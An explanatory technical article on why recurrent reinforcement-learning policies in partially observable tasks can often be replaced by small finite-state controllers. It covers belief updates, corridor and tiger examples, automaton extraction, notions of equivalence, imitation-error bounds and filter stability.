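# Why recurrent neural network policies often have small finite-state equivalents, and how that is tested in partially observable control

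## Partial observability, recurrent policies and finite-state controllers

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into its next action. In many tasks the agent cannot see everything that matters. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an office robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of a floor, but not whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. Such an agent needs memory, and a common way to supply it is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of real numbers from one time step to the next and updates it with every new observation.

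A machine with a handful of discrete memory states can often replace a recurrent policy's memory vector with little loss of reward, even though the vector can in principle take infinitely many values. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) hypothesized that this is because in many cases the continuous memory tracks one or more discrete concepts. They added that not every recurrent policy will have a compact discrete form. For some partially observable problems, the best policy needs infinite memory, so no finite machine can match it exactly.

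People want recurrent policies to have small finite-state equivalents mainly because finite machines are easier to check. A machine with four memory states fits on a page, and a person can follow its arrows, though someone still has to work out what the labels on the arrows mean, which can be hard when the observations are images. The larger benefit is being able to compute the policy's value, which is its expected total reward or its probability of reaching a goal. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can be done for a finite machine if one has a model of the environment, whereas computing the value of a recurrent policy in closed form is in general intractable. The usual substitute is to simulate the policy many times and average the results, but this gives only an estimate. For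 example, a thousand simulated episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Verifying the network directly is possible only in restricted cases. According to *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021), the analyst must first fix a sequence length and unroll the network into a feedforward network with that many layers. Checking every possible sequence of that length is then intractable. Existing solver-based methods for feedforward networks scale exponentially with network size and assume a simple type of unit, which excludes the most common recurrent designs.

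### The decision problem

The standard model of acting under incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the formulation of Kaelbling and colleagues it has six parts:

- a finite set S of states of the world;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s;
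- a finite set Ω of observations;
- an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The agent never sees the state itself. It acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that may be noisy or that many states may share. Later authors, including Carr and colleagues and Hudák and colleagues, often assume that the state alone determines the observation. This assumption loses no generality, because a larger set of states can encode the randomness in the observations.

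In general, a policy maps each history, the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step, to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy is the special case that depends only on the current observation. Kaelbling and colleagues call this approach naive because the agent behaves identically in every place that looks the same. Randomizing the agent's actions helps somewhat, because it can break a loop in which the agent would otherwise repeat the same mistake forever, but it cannot recover information the agent has discarded.

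Histories grow without limit, so an agent needs some summary of them. The classical summary is the belief, the probability distribution over the underlying states given the history. When an agent with belief b takes action a and observes o, its new belief in state s′ follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, the factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

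Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with the goal in cell 3. The goal looks different from the other three cells, which look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. Suppose the agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. It can now be in cell 1 only if the move failed from cell 1 or cell 2, which has probability 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.067. It can be in cell 2 only if it moved successfully from cell 1, and in cell 4 only if it started there and moved successfully into the east wall. Each of these has probability 0.3. Dividing by the total of 0.667 gives a new belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for cells 1 to 4. If the agent moves east a second time and still does not see the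 goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74.

The belief is a sufficient statistic: once the agent has it, nothing else in the history would improve the agent's knowledge of the current state or increase its expected reward. Belief is therefore the natural benchmark for any other kind of memory. However, the agent needs a correct model to compute it, the computation per update grows with the square of the number of states, and the number of beliefs the agent might reach grows exponentially with the number of steps.

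### Two ways to carry memory

A recurrent policy replaces the belief with a hidden state h, a vector of d real numbers that serves as its memory. An update function u computes the new hidden state from the old one and the latest observation, hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, oₜ). An action function π maps the hidden state to a distribution over actions, from which the agent draws aₜ. Training adjusts the weights of both functions to raise the reward. The usual designs for u are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose gates regulate what enters the memory and what stays in it. The definition does not require h to represent a belief or anything else that a person would recognise.

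Koul and colleagues used a GRU with a hidden state of d = 32 numbers in their Atari experiments. If a computer stores each number in 32 bits, the hidden state can take at most 2¹⁰²⁴ values, so a network on real hardware is already a finite-state machine. Saying that a recurrent policy has a finite-state equivalent is therefore informative only when the number of memory states is small.

A finite-state controller (FSC) is structured like a recurrent policy, but its memory takes values in a finite set instead of a vector space. Hudák and colleagues define it by a finite set N of memory nodes, an initial node n₀, an action rule and a memory update. For each pair of node and observation, the action rule gives a distribution over actions and the memory update gives a distribution over next nodes. Carr and colleagues also let the memory update depend on the action just taken. A controller is a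 Moore machine if its action depends only on the node, and a Mealy machine if its action also depends on the observation. A controller with only one node is a memoryless policy.

Finite controllers predate their use with neural networks, and in some problems they perform as well as a policy based on the belief. In the tiger problem, an example used by Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It can open a door or, for a small penalty, listen for the tiger, which identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed behind one at random. An agent that starts with no information does best in the long run by listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then opening the opposite door. A controller with five nodes can carry out this policy: three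 for listening, when the running difference is −1, 0 or +1, and one for opening each door. The agent acts by following transitions between these nodes, without calculating probabilities.

Once the controller is fixed, the pair of world state and memory node changes according to known probabilities, so it forms a Markov chain. The controller's value can then be found by solving a system of linear equations with one equation per pair. The same construction fails for a recurrent policy, because its memory is a real vector rather than one of a finite set of nodes.

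### A cue and a corridor

A simple task shows the difference between what a network stores and what its behaviour requires it to store. An agent sees a cue that reads "left" or "right" with equal probability. It then walks down a corridor of identical cells to a junction, where it must turn the way the cue indicated, with nothing there to show the correct side.

Bakker introduced this design, the T-maze, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) as a test of long-term memory. In his version, the agent observes 011 or 110 in the starting cell, 101 in every corridor cell and 010 at the junction. It receives a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. Researchers still use the task, often as the easy case in a harder series. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is the one-corridor version of an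 "Endless T-Maze", whose longer versions require the agent to overwrite an old cue with a new one.

A memoryless policy cannot do better than chance here. At the junction it receives the same observation whichever cue was shown earlier, so it turns left with some fixed probability p. It succeeds with probability p when the cue was "left" and 1 − p when the cue was "right", and these average one half for every p. A policy that uses the last k observations does no better once the corridor has more than k cells.

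Two memory nodes solve the task completely. Call them L and R, and let the controller start in L (the choice is arbitrary, since the cue overwrites it):

| Observation | Action in node L | Action in node R | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue "left" | forward | forward | L |
| Cue "right" | forward | forward | R |
| Corridor cell | forward | forward | same as before |
| Junction | turn left | turn right | same as before |

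The table doesn't depend on the corridor's length, so the same controller works for five cells or five thousand. Two nodes are the minimum, because a controller with one node is memoryless and succeeds half the time. The same table would also handle a series of corridors with a new cue at the start of each, because a cue sets the node regardless of the previous one.

The two nodes store less information than the belief does. If an agent knows the layout and counts its steps, its belief records both the side of the goal and its own position in the corridor, which changes at every step. The position does not affect what the agent should do, so the controller omits it. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of reasoning exact by defining the least memory a recurrent system needs to reproduce a given expert's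 actions. It also presents a solver that certifies this minimum for small tasks. On two standard benchmarks, one of them a T-maze, the certified minimum does not depend on the length of the delay.

In the same corridor, the cue moves the hidden state of a recurrent network with 32 hidden units to one of two vectors. At each corridor cell, the network applies the same function to its hidden state, which changes unless it is exactly a fixed point of that function. A ten-cell corridor can therefore take the network through ten vectors after "left" and ten others after "right", and a longer corridor can add more. Bakker also built a noisy version in which two of the three numbers in every corridor observation are random, so the hidden state will practically never take the same value twice. Despite this variety, the network acts correctly at the junction if every vector that can follow "left"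 leads to a left turn there and every vector that can follow "right" leads to a right turn. In that case, the vectors in the first group can all be labelled L and those in the second R, and the labels behave exactly like the two nodes in the table.

The condition can fail if the hidden state drifts during a long walk until the two groups overlap. The network then turns the wrong way, although the task still needs only one bit. Training can also fail to produce the two groups at all. Bakker trained ten LSTM networks at each of several corridor lengths from 5 to 70. All ten succeeded at every length up to 50, and the success rate declined gradually beyond that. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a related task with a cue, a delay and a question. The memory required did not grow with the delay, but none of their 32 training runs with two or three bits to remember across 100 steps produced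 an adequate memory. The size of the smallest controller is therefore a poor guide to how hard the behaviour is to learn.

Even when a two-node controller suffices, there is a practical case for training a recurrent network first and then using extraction, the construction of a finite-state controller that imitates the trained policy. Gradient-based training finds good behaviour in a continuous space more easily than existing methods find it among discrete machines. Bakker's comparison partly supports this. One of his alternatives was a table-based learner with a single memory bit that it could switch on and off, so it was effectively searching for the two-node controller itself. It did worst of the three methods he tried. He thought this was probably because it does not compute how past events affect performance and so has little to guide its search. Eighteen years later, Koul and colleagues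 could not train high-performing networks with discrete memory from scratch on Atari games, although ordinary recurrent networks learned the games well. Hudák and colleagues note that planning methods that search for controllers directly also face a difficulty, because the space of possible controllers is enormous.

The corridor is a favourable case for a finite-state controller because what the agent must remember is already discrete. In Bakker's other test, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart without seeing the velocity of either. The two push actions swapped their effects in half of the episodes, and a signal shown only during the first second indicated which rule applied. The rule is one bit, like the corridor cue, but the agent must also keep estimating the velocities, which are continuous and have no obvious small set of labels.

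### From formal languages to control policies

Researchers tried to extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks decades before the idea was applied to control. The early work concerned regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise, such as the set of binary strings that never contain three zeros in a row. Researchers trained a network to accept or reject strings, then checked whether its hidden state had come to resemble the states of the automaton. By 1989, Cleeremans and colleagues had concluded that clusters of hidden activations can correspond to automaton states, and in 1992 Giles and colleagues extracted complete automata.

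Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, confirmed that hidden states form clusters but found that the clusters become unstable on long strings. A conference version, *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, gives the details. The networks had four or five hidden units and learned from 100 to 300 short strings. In every experiment the hidden states clustered during training, and grouping them produced machines equivalent to the smallest correct automata. On strings much longer than the training strings, however, the clusters drifted into one another in 14 of 15 networks, and the networks could no longer classify the strings. The researchers fixed this by forcing the hidden state onto a few discrete values at every step, both during and after training. This made the memory stable at any string length and lengthened training by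 about 30%.

Others kept the continuous network and discretised it only after training. *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, by Das and Mozer, objects that this training does not take the later discretisation into account. Even so, the extracted automata could be more accurate than the networks. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on a language defined by a random ten-state automaton and tested them on strings of a thousand symbols. After training on a thousand examples, the networks misclassified 4.59% of the test strings on average, while the smallest extracted automata that agreed with the training data misclassified 0.02%. Both the networks and the automata did badly when there were only 50 training examples.

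The setting made it easier for an extracted machine to outperform the network it came from. The correct answer was a finite automaton by construction, so discretisation could remove the network's errors without removing anything the task needed. These experiments are good evidence that training can produce approximately discrete memory when the task has discrete structure, but they provide little evidence about how often control tasks have such structure.

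Koul and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to control policies, and to their knowledge they were the first to do so for continuous recurrent policies. Unlike a network that accepts or rejects strings, a policy chooses among actions. Its observations may be images instead of symbols from a short alphabet, and for a game such as Pong nobody knows the correct machine in advance. Their method discretises both the hidden state and the observations, records the transitions that occur in play, and merges equivalent states. In Pong this first gave between 373 and 383 discrete states, depending on the settings, and merging reduced them to three or four with no change in the score of 21.

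In the three-state Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the trained policy was not using its memory. The machine is small for that reason, not because it compactly summarizes a long history. In Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing, by contrast, the extracted machines used both memory and observations.

Koul and colleagues mainly wanted to understand what the networks were doing. In 2021, Carr and colleagues adopted their discretisation method to check whether an extracted controller met a formal specification. They ran the controller in a known POMDP, checked it with verification software, and retrained the network or enlarged the controller when it did not meet the specification. Hudák and colleagues (2026) also compute the value of the controllers they extract, but their black-box extraction methods need only the network's behaviour.

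## What it means for a controller to be equivalent, and small

Calling an extracted controller "equivalent" to the recurrent policy it imitates can mean at least five different things:

- Exact equivalence: after every possible history, including those the environment never produces, both choose the same actions with the same probabilities.
- Equivalence on reachable histories: the same holds after every history that can occur when the policy runs in its environment.
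- High fidelity: the two agree on a large share of the steps in a sample of histories.
- Near-equal value: their expected total rewards, or their probabilities of reaching the goal, are close.
- Same verdict: both meet a given specification or both violate it. A specification might be "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9" or "crash with probability at most 0.01".

Exact equivalence implies equivalence on reachable histories, which implies the other three. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. If the action probabilities match after every history that can occur, each episode is equally likely under both policies. The two policies therefore have the same value and satisfy the same specifications about what happens in the environment.

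None of the other implications holds in general:

| What holds | What can still fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence on reachable histories | Exact equivalence | One controller would overwrite its memory if it saw a second cue, and the other would ignore the second cue. The task has only one cue. |
| High fidelity | Near-equal value; same verdict | In a very long corridor, a controller that always turns left agrees with a perfect policy on 99.9% of steps and reaches the goal half the time. |
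| Near-equal value; same verdict | High fidelity | Two buttons have the same effect. The policy always presses one and the controller always presses the other. |
| Near-equal value | Same verdict | One policy always earns 10. The other earns 20 in half of its episodes and crashes in the rest, earning nothing. |
| Same verdict | Near-equal value | The specification asks for a success probability of at least 0.9. One policy achieves 0.91 and the other 1. |

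A small difference in value can also determine whether a policy meets a requirement. On one drone benchmark, Hudák and colleagues report a typical success probability of 0.61 for their networks and 0.58 for the controllers they extracted. At those values, the networks would meet a requirement of at least 0.6 and the controllers would not.

Most published results on control policies concern the value a controller achieves or whether it meets a specification. Koul and colleagues call their machines near-equivalent mainly because of their game scores. Hudák and colleagues test whether their controllers have sufficient fidelity by comparing values. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) aim to extract a controller that meets a specification, so a controller that does is good enough even if it rarely agrees with the network.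 In their example, three states look the same and the agent must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one node can only choose between "up" and "down" with fixed probabilities, but one with two nodes can meet the requirement by alternating between them.

Which claim matters depends on which policy will run. If the controller replaces the network, its own value and verdict are enough, and its resemblance to the network is only a way to obtain a good controller. If the network stays in use and the controller serves to explain or certify it, the user needs a bound on how much the two differ.

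### When an exact finite controller exists

A controller can treat two histories as the same if the difference between them can no longer affect its actions. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s makes this idea precise for machines that accept or reject strings. The textbook chapter *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) gives an automaton in which the inputs bab and abb lead to two different states. Any further input produces the same result from both states, so merging them would not change which strings the automaton accepts.

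The same idea works for policies. Two histories g and h are equivalent under a policy π if π behaves identically after both, whatever happens next, so that π(gw) = π(hw) for every continuation w. For a Moore machine, w may be empty. For a Mealy machine, which uses the current observation when it acts, w must contain at least one new observation. A finite controller that reproduces π exactly exists if and only if this relation divides the histories into finitely many classes, and the smallest such controller has one node per class.

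To prove this, first suppose that a controller with k nodes reproduces π. Any two histories that lead it to the same node are equivalent, because the controller behaves identically from then on, so there are at most k classes. Now suppose that the number of classes is finite, and let each class be a node. Two equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same observation extends both, so each class and observation determine a single next class, which gives the memory update. The policy's behaviour within each class gives the action rule.

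*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states the theorem for Mealy machines. Game theorists use the same count for strategies in repeated games. *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) defines a strategy's complexity as the number of distinct strategies it induces in subgames, which equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that describes it.

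In the corridor task, the two-node controller has two classes. "Left" followed by five corridor cells is equivalent to "left" followed by five thousand, since any continuation leads to the same actions after both. "Left" and "right" are not equivalent, because the agent must turn different ways if the junction comes next. In general, an exact controller needs at least k nodes if there are k histories such that, for every pair of them, some continuation leads to different actions.

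A slightly different task has no finite solution if the corridor can have any length. Suppose the agent must walk back from the junction and stop in the cell where it started, which looks like every other cell. After n steps out it must take n steps back, so each n forms its own class, and there are infinitely many classes. If the corridor is limited to 1,000 cells, the number of classes is finite but still large.

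For a trained network, exact equivalence can require nodes that only reproduce the network's faults. A network might, for example, remember the cue "right" for up to 500 corridor cells and turn left after any longer walk. The histories with "right" followed by 0 to 500 cells are each in a different class, because they differ in how much further the network can walk before it forgets. The histories after which it will turn left form one more class, so an exact copy needs 502 nodes. If no corridor in the environment is longer than 50 cells, the usual two nodes are still equivalent on reachable histories. In corridors longer than 500 cells, the two-node controller would do better than the network.

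Considering only reachable histories can therefore make the controller much smaller, but counting classes no longer gives the minimum size. At the start of an episode, the next observation can only be a cue, so no possible continuation distinguishes the empty history from "left" or from "right". One node can therefore serve for the start and either "left" or "right", but not for all three. There can be several smallest controllers, which is why the choice of starting node in the corridor was arbitrary.

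The theorem also assumes deterministic memory updates, whereas the controllers of Hudák and colleagues can choose the next node at random. After a given history, such a controller is in each node with some probability, and across histories these probabilities can take infinitely many values. A controller with a few nodes and random updates can therefore behave in ways that no finite controller with deterministic updates matches exactly.

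### Why high fidelity does not guarantee value

If the corridor has 598 cells, an episode takes 600 steps, including the cue and the junction. A memoryless controller that walks forward and always turns left agrees with a perfect policy on all 599 forward moves and on half of the turns, so on average they disagree on 0.5 steps in 600, or about 0.08%. The controller still succeeds only half as often, because it needs memory at the junction, a single step that barely affects the average.

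Koul and colleagues ran into a similar problem in the Atari game Breakout. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The extracted machines did not press it and timed out, scoring between 377 and 423, compared with 773 for the network.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on how much an imitator can lose in this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it for costs between 0 and 1 per step. If e is the average probability per step that the copy's action differs from the original's, in situations that the original policy encounters, then the copy's expected total cost over T steps is at most T²e higher than the original's. The same bound holds for the loss of reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

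With e = 0.001 and T = 600, the bound is 360 out of a possible 600, so 99.9% agreement guarantees only that the copy loses no more than 60% of the maximum reward. The bound has one factor of T because the copy can make a mistake at any of T steps, so the chance of at least one mistake can be as high as 600 × 0.001 = 0.6. It has a second factor of T because a mistake can spoil up to T steps.

This worst case is possible. Suppose the original policy earns 1 at every step of a 600-step episode, and a copy makes a fatal mistake at the first step in 60% of episodes but otherwise agrees with it. The average disagreement rate is 0.6/600 = 0.001, and the expected loss is 360. If the copy instead has a 0.001 chance of a fatal mistake at each step, the expected loss is about 149, which is still about a quarter of the original policy's total reward.

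The loss is much smaller when the agent can recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues also show that if taking one wrong action and then following the original policy never adds more than u to the cost, the total extra cost is at most uTe. For u = 5 and the same numbers as before, that is 3 instead of 360. However, e must now be the disagreement rate in situations that the copy encounters. This is easy to measure for an extracted controller because the network is still available. One can run the controller, feed the same histories to the network, and compare their actions. This bound doesn't help in the corridor, because the agent cannot undo a wrong turn.

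The share of episodes with any disagreement is more informative than the share of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the loss in value is at most this share multiplied by the range of the total reward. In the 598-cell corridor, the two policies disagree in half of the episodes, and the success rate falls by half. The result also suggests a practical test, which is to run the network for 1,000 episodes and compare its actions with those the controller would have taken. If the two never disagree, then at 95% confidence the controller loses at most about 0.3% of the reward range.

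For policies that randomise, one has to compare action probabilities rather than individual actions, because two identical policies that each toss a fair coin agree only half of the time. Koul and colleagues fine-tuned their discretised networks to match the original network's probabilities for all actions, and found this significantly more stable than training them to output the same action.

### Counting nodes and table rows

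The number of memory nodes depends on the type of machine. The two-node corridor controller is a Mealy machine, since it can either walk forward or turn left in node L. A Moore machine has only one action per node, so it needs four nodes to produce the same behaviour. In the table below, the machine first moves to the node indicated by its observation and then takes that node's action.

| Node | Action | After cue "left" | After cue "right" | After corridor cell | After junction |
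|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-L | forward | Walk-L | Walk-R | Walk-L | Turn-L |
| Walk-R | forward | Walk-L | Walk-R | Walk-R | Turn-R |
| Turn-L | turn left | Walk-L | Walk-R | Walk-L | Turn-L |
| Turn-R | turn right | Walk-L | Walk-R | Walk-R | Turn-R |

Walk-L and Turn-L have identical transitions and differ only in their action. They store the same information, so a Mealy machine can merge them. The same is true of Walk-R and Turn-R.

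A Moore machine never needs fewer nodes than the smallest equivalent Mealy machine. Converting a Mealy machine with k nodes and deterministic actions to a Moore machine may require up to k nodes per available action. The three-state Pong machine of Koul and colleagues is a Moore machine with one state for each of three actions. Since the current observation alone determines the action, these states represent no memory, and a Mealy machine would need only one node. Hudák and colleagues chose Mealy controllers because they need fewer nodes, so three nodes in their work can represent memory.

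A controller with few nodes can still have a huge table. Hudák and colleagues extracted three-node controllers on a benchmark called evade-n17, which has about 158,000 observations. The table needs a row for each pair of node and observation, or about 474,000 rows. Each row contains probabilities for seven actions and three next nodes, so the whole table can hold nearly four million independent numbers. The recurrent layer of the original network, an LSTM with 32 units and 64 inputs, has only about 12,400 weights. The controller is small in that its memory has only three possible states, but its table is too large for a person to read. On their maze benchmark, which has 22 observations, a three-node controller needs only 66 rows.

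Koul and colleagues reduce the table by merging observations that have the same effect on the machine. Their smallest Pong machine has three states and ten observation symbols, so its table has 30 entries. Their largest Boxing machine has 14 states and 119 symbols, or 1,666 entries. These tables leave out part of the policy, because a neural network still has to translate each image into a symbol.

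The number of nodes matters more than the number of rows for computing the controller's value, because there is one equation for each pair of world state and node. Evade-n17 has about 314,000 states, so three nodes give about 942,000 equations and six would give twice as many. The number of different observations does not affect this count.

### Discovered and imposed sizes

An extracted controller may have three nodes because the extraction method found only three or because the researchers allowed no more than three. The Pong machine is an example of the first. Koul and colleagues encoded the hidden state in at least 64 units with three possible values each, which allows at least 3 × 10³⁰ combinations. The network visited fewer than 400 of them during play, even before equivalent states were merged, so the limit had no practical effect on the result. Carr and colleagues used the same kind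 of encoding in 2020 but treated the number of units as an adjustable limit on the controller's size. With three units, for example, the controller can have at most 27 nodes.

The three nodes on evade-n17 were the maximum that Hudák and colleagues allowed their own extraction method. They set the same limit on all seven problems with a single known model, and the average size was 3.0 on each. On the same problems they also used Alergia, which merges histories whose observed futures are statistically similar, so the number of nodes depends on the data. Its controllers averaged between 4 and 20 nodes.

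The controller an algorithm finds is not necessarily the smallest possible. On the maze benchmark, the Alergia controllers had 20 nodes and a typical value of 8.52, while those limited to three nodes reached 8.54. Each result shows that a given number of nodes is enough to reach a given value. Showing that fewer would not be enough requires a separate argument, such as a set of histories that the controller has to tell apart.

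A limit also changes what theory can guarantee about the extraction. Foster and colleagues consider fitting a copy by maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the candidate that makes the original policy's recorded actions most probable. If the original is deterministic and is itself among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss in value is at most

8R · log(2M/δ) / n

where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of recorded episodes. The length of an episode does not appear, except through R. For deterministic controllers with two nodes, four observations and three actions, as in the corridor, M is 6⁸. About 1,440 episodes then guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the reward range, at 95% confidence. For three nodes and the observations and actions of evade-n17, the same guarantee would take more than 100 million episodes, because log M grows with the number of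 table rows. This is a worst-case figure. Hudák and colleagues recorded only about a million steps and lost almost no value, probably in part because they fitted a neural network that can treat similar observations alike.

If the limit is too low for any candidate to reproduce the original, the guarantee no longer applies, and maximum likelihood can choose badly even with unlimited data. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for models that generate sequences of T symbols. The model has one adjustable parameter, which applies in both a common situation and a rare one that occurs with probability 1/T. One setting is exactly right in the common situation, so its overall error is only of order 1/T. But maximum likelihood adds up penalties over all T steps of the rare situation, and the total outweighs the situation's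 low probability. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the setting that suits the rare situation better, and the resulting error does not shrink as T grows.

Better fitting methods can avoid part of this problem. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the amplification is avoidable in principle, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only so far. Jiang and colleagues find that, for their class of models, the best efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can still multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor of order √T. Their models are not finite-state controllers, so these rates may not apply here, but a controller with too few nodes faces the same difficulty. It must use one memory node for situations that the network treats differently, and fitting it to the network's actions may settle that compromise in a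 way that loses a lot of reward.

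## The argument from the task: good control often needs little memory

Whether a controller with few nodes can do well depends first on the task. The simplest argument that small controllers are common has two premises: many POMDPs have a small controller whose value is close to the optimum (the best value any policy can achieve), and training usually finds policies close to the optimum. If both are true, a small controller can probably achieve nearly the same value as a well-trained recurrent policy.

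The first premise alone guarantees that a small replacement for the network exists. If a small controller comes within 1% of the optimum, no other policy can outperform it by more than that 1%, however good or bad the training was. The second premise only rules out the possibility that the replacement is much better than the network.

This helps the argument, because the evidence for the second premise is mixed. Hudák and colleagues report that their method, which trains a network and extracts a controller from it, outperforms leading solvers on problems with many states. But those solvers are approximate too, and nobody knows the optimum for most large problems. The failed training runs of Bakker and of Li and colleagues show that training can miss a good policy even when a tiny controller would be perfect.

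### Finitely many relevant beliefs

An agent that can reach only finitely many beliefs can act optimally with a finite controller that has one node per belief. The five-node controller for the tiger problem is an example. Under its policy, the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left is always 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.97. Opening a door resets the belief to 0.5, so no other beliefs arise.

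*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction, with one node per belief, whenever the set of reachable beliefs is finite, as it always is if the world can never return to an earlier state. The agent often needs fewer nodes. One of the paper's examples has nine beliefs, but three nodes are enough for the optimal policy. In another, the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs, but one node is enough because the best policy takes the same action at every step. That policy reaches the target in 4 steps on average, while the policy found by a program that explored 1,000 of the beliefs takes about 4.1.

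The number of nodes therefore depends on how many groups of beliefs the agent has to tell apart. A policy based on beliefs divides the space of all beliefs into regions, with one action for each. Remembering only the region may not be enough, because the same observation can take two beliefs in one region to different regions. In that case, one can split the region and check again. If the splitting eventually stops, the pieces are the nodes of a finite controller, because every belief in a piece leads to the same action and each observation takes all of them to the same next piece. In the 1970s, Edward Sondik showed that the splitting does stop if the policy is what he called finitely transient, meaning that after some fixed number of steps the belief can no longer fall on a boundary between regions with different actions.

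In 1998, Eric Hansen published a method that improves a finite controller directly. It first solves a system of linear equations to find the value of each node in each state of the world. It then considers every possible new node, defined by an action and the existing node to move to after each observation. It adds those that would have a higher value than every existing node for some belief, and removes old nodes that have a lower value than a new one in every state. If rewards are discounted, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1, the controller comes within any chosen distance of the optimum after finitely many rounds. However, it can grow quickly. With 4 actions, 10 nodes and 5 observations, there are 4 × 10⁵ candidates for a new node.

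With discounting, some finite controller is always nearly optimal. If γ = 0.95, everything that happens after the first 90 steps contributes at most 1% of the largest possible total reward, so the agent can ignore it. But a controller that remembers every possible sequence of up to 90 two-valued observations has about 10²⁷ nodes, so discounting alone does not show that a small controller is enough.

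### Why old observations often stop mattering

Memory can be much smaller if the agent can safely forget old observations. Suppose two agents start with different beliefs, then take the same actions and receive the same observations. If their beliefs grow closer over time, the problem has a property called filter stability. Old events then have little effect on the current belief, and a policy that uses only the last N steps can be nearly optimal. Filter stability can arise because the world changes so much that knowing its old state barely helps predict its current one, or because recent observations are informative enough to make old ones redundant.

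Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, prove a version of this with an explicit rate. Their condition uses the overlap between two probability distributions, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Let d be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and let q be the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. Define

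α = (1 − d)(2 − q).

If α is below 1, the expected distance between the two agents' beliefs after n steps is at most 2αⁿ, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. The loss from using a window of N steps is then at most a constant times (αγ)ᴺ, if γ is small enough.

A four-state example from *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) shows that this guarantee can be far from implying a small controller. The agent has two actions, and under either of them any two states share at least half of their next-state probability, so d = 1/2. A sensor indicates which half of the state space the world is in and is wrong with probability ε, so q = 2ε and α = 1 − ε. With an error rate of 10%, α is 0.9, and bringing 2αⁿ down to 0.01 takes a window of about 50 steps, for which there are about 10³⁰ possibilities. The guarantee also requires γ to be below 0.2 under the general estimate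 that Kara and Yüksel give for one of their constants, so a reward two steps ahead counts for less than 4% as much as an immediate one. They also prove a bound that allows a larger γ, but it depends on the worst-case difference between beliefs instead of the average.

Forgetting can be faster than the formula suggests. Kara and Yüksel simulated a machine that can break down and that the agent can repair, with γ = 0.8 and windows of up to five steps. The loss fell as the window grew, even in two settings where α was above 1. It fell faster when the sensor was wrong 1% of the time than when it was wrong 30% of the time, although α is higher for the better sensor. These results are approximate because Kara and Yüksel measured the loss relative to the longest window they tried, not to the true optimum.

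*Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) also supports the second premise in this setting. It shows that, under filter stability, a learner that keeps a table of windows reaches a near-optimal policy. The result covers tables, not recurrent networks.

A window fails when a single old observation stays important, like the cue in the corridor task. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) argues more generally that without forgetting, finding guarantees for windows seems hopeless, because the important information could lie arbitrarily far back.

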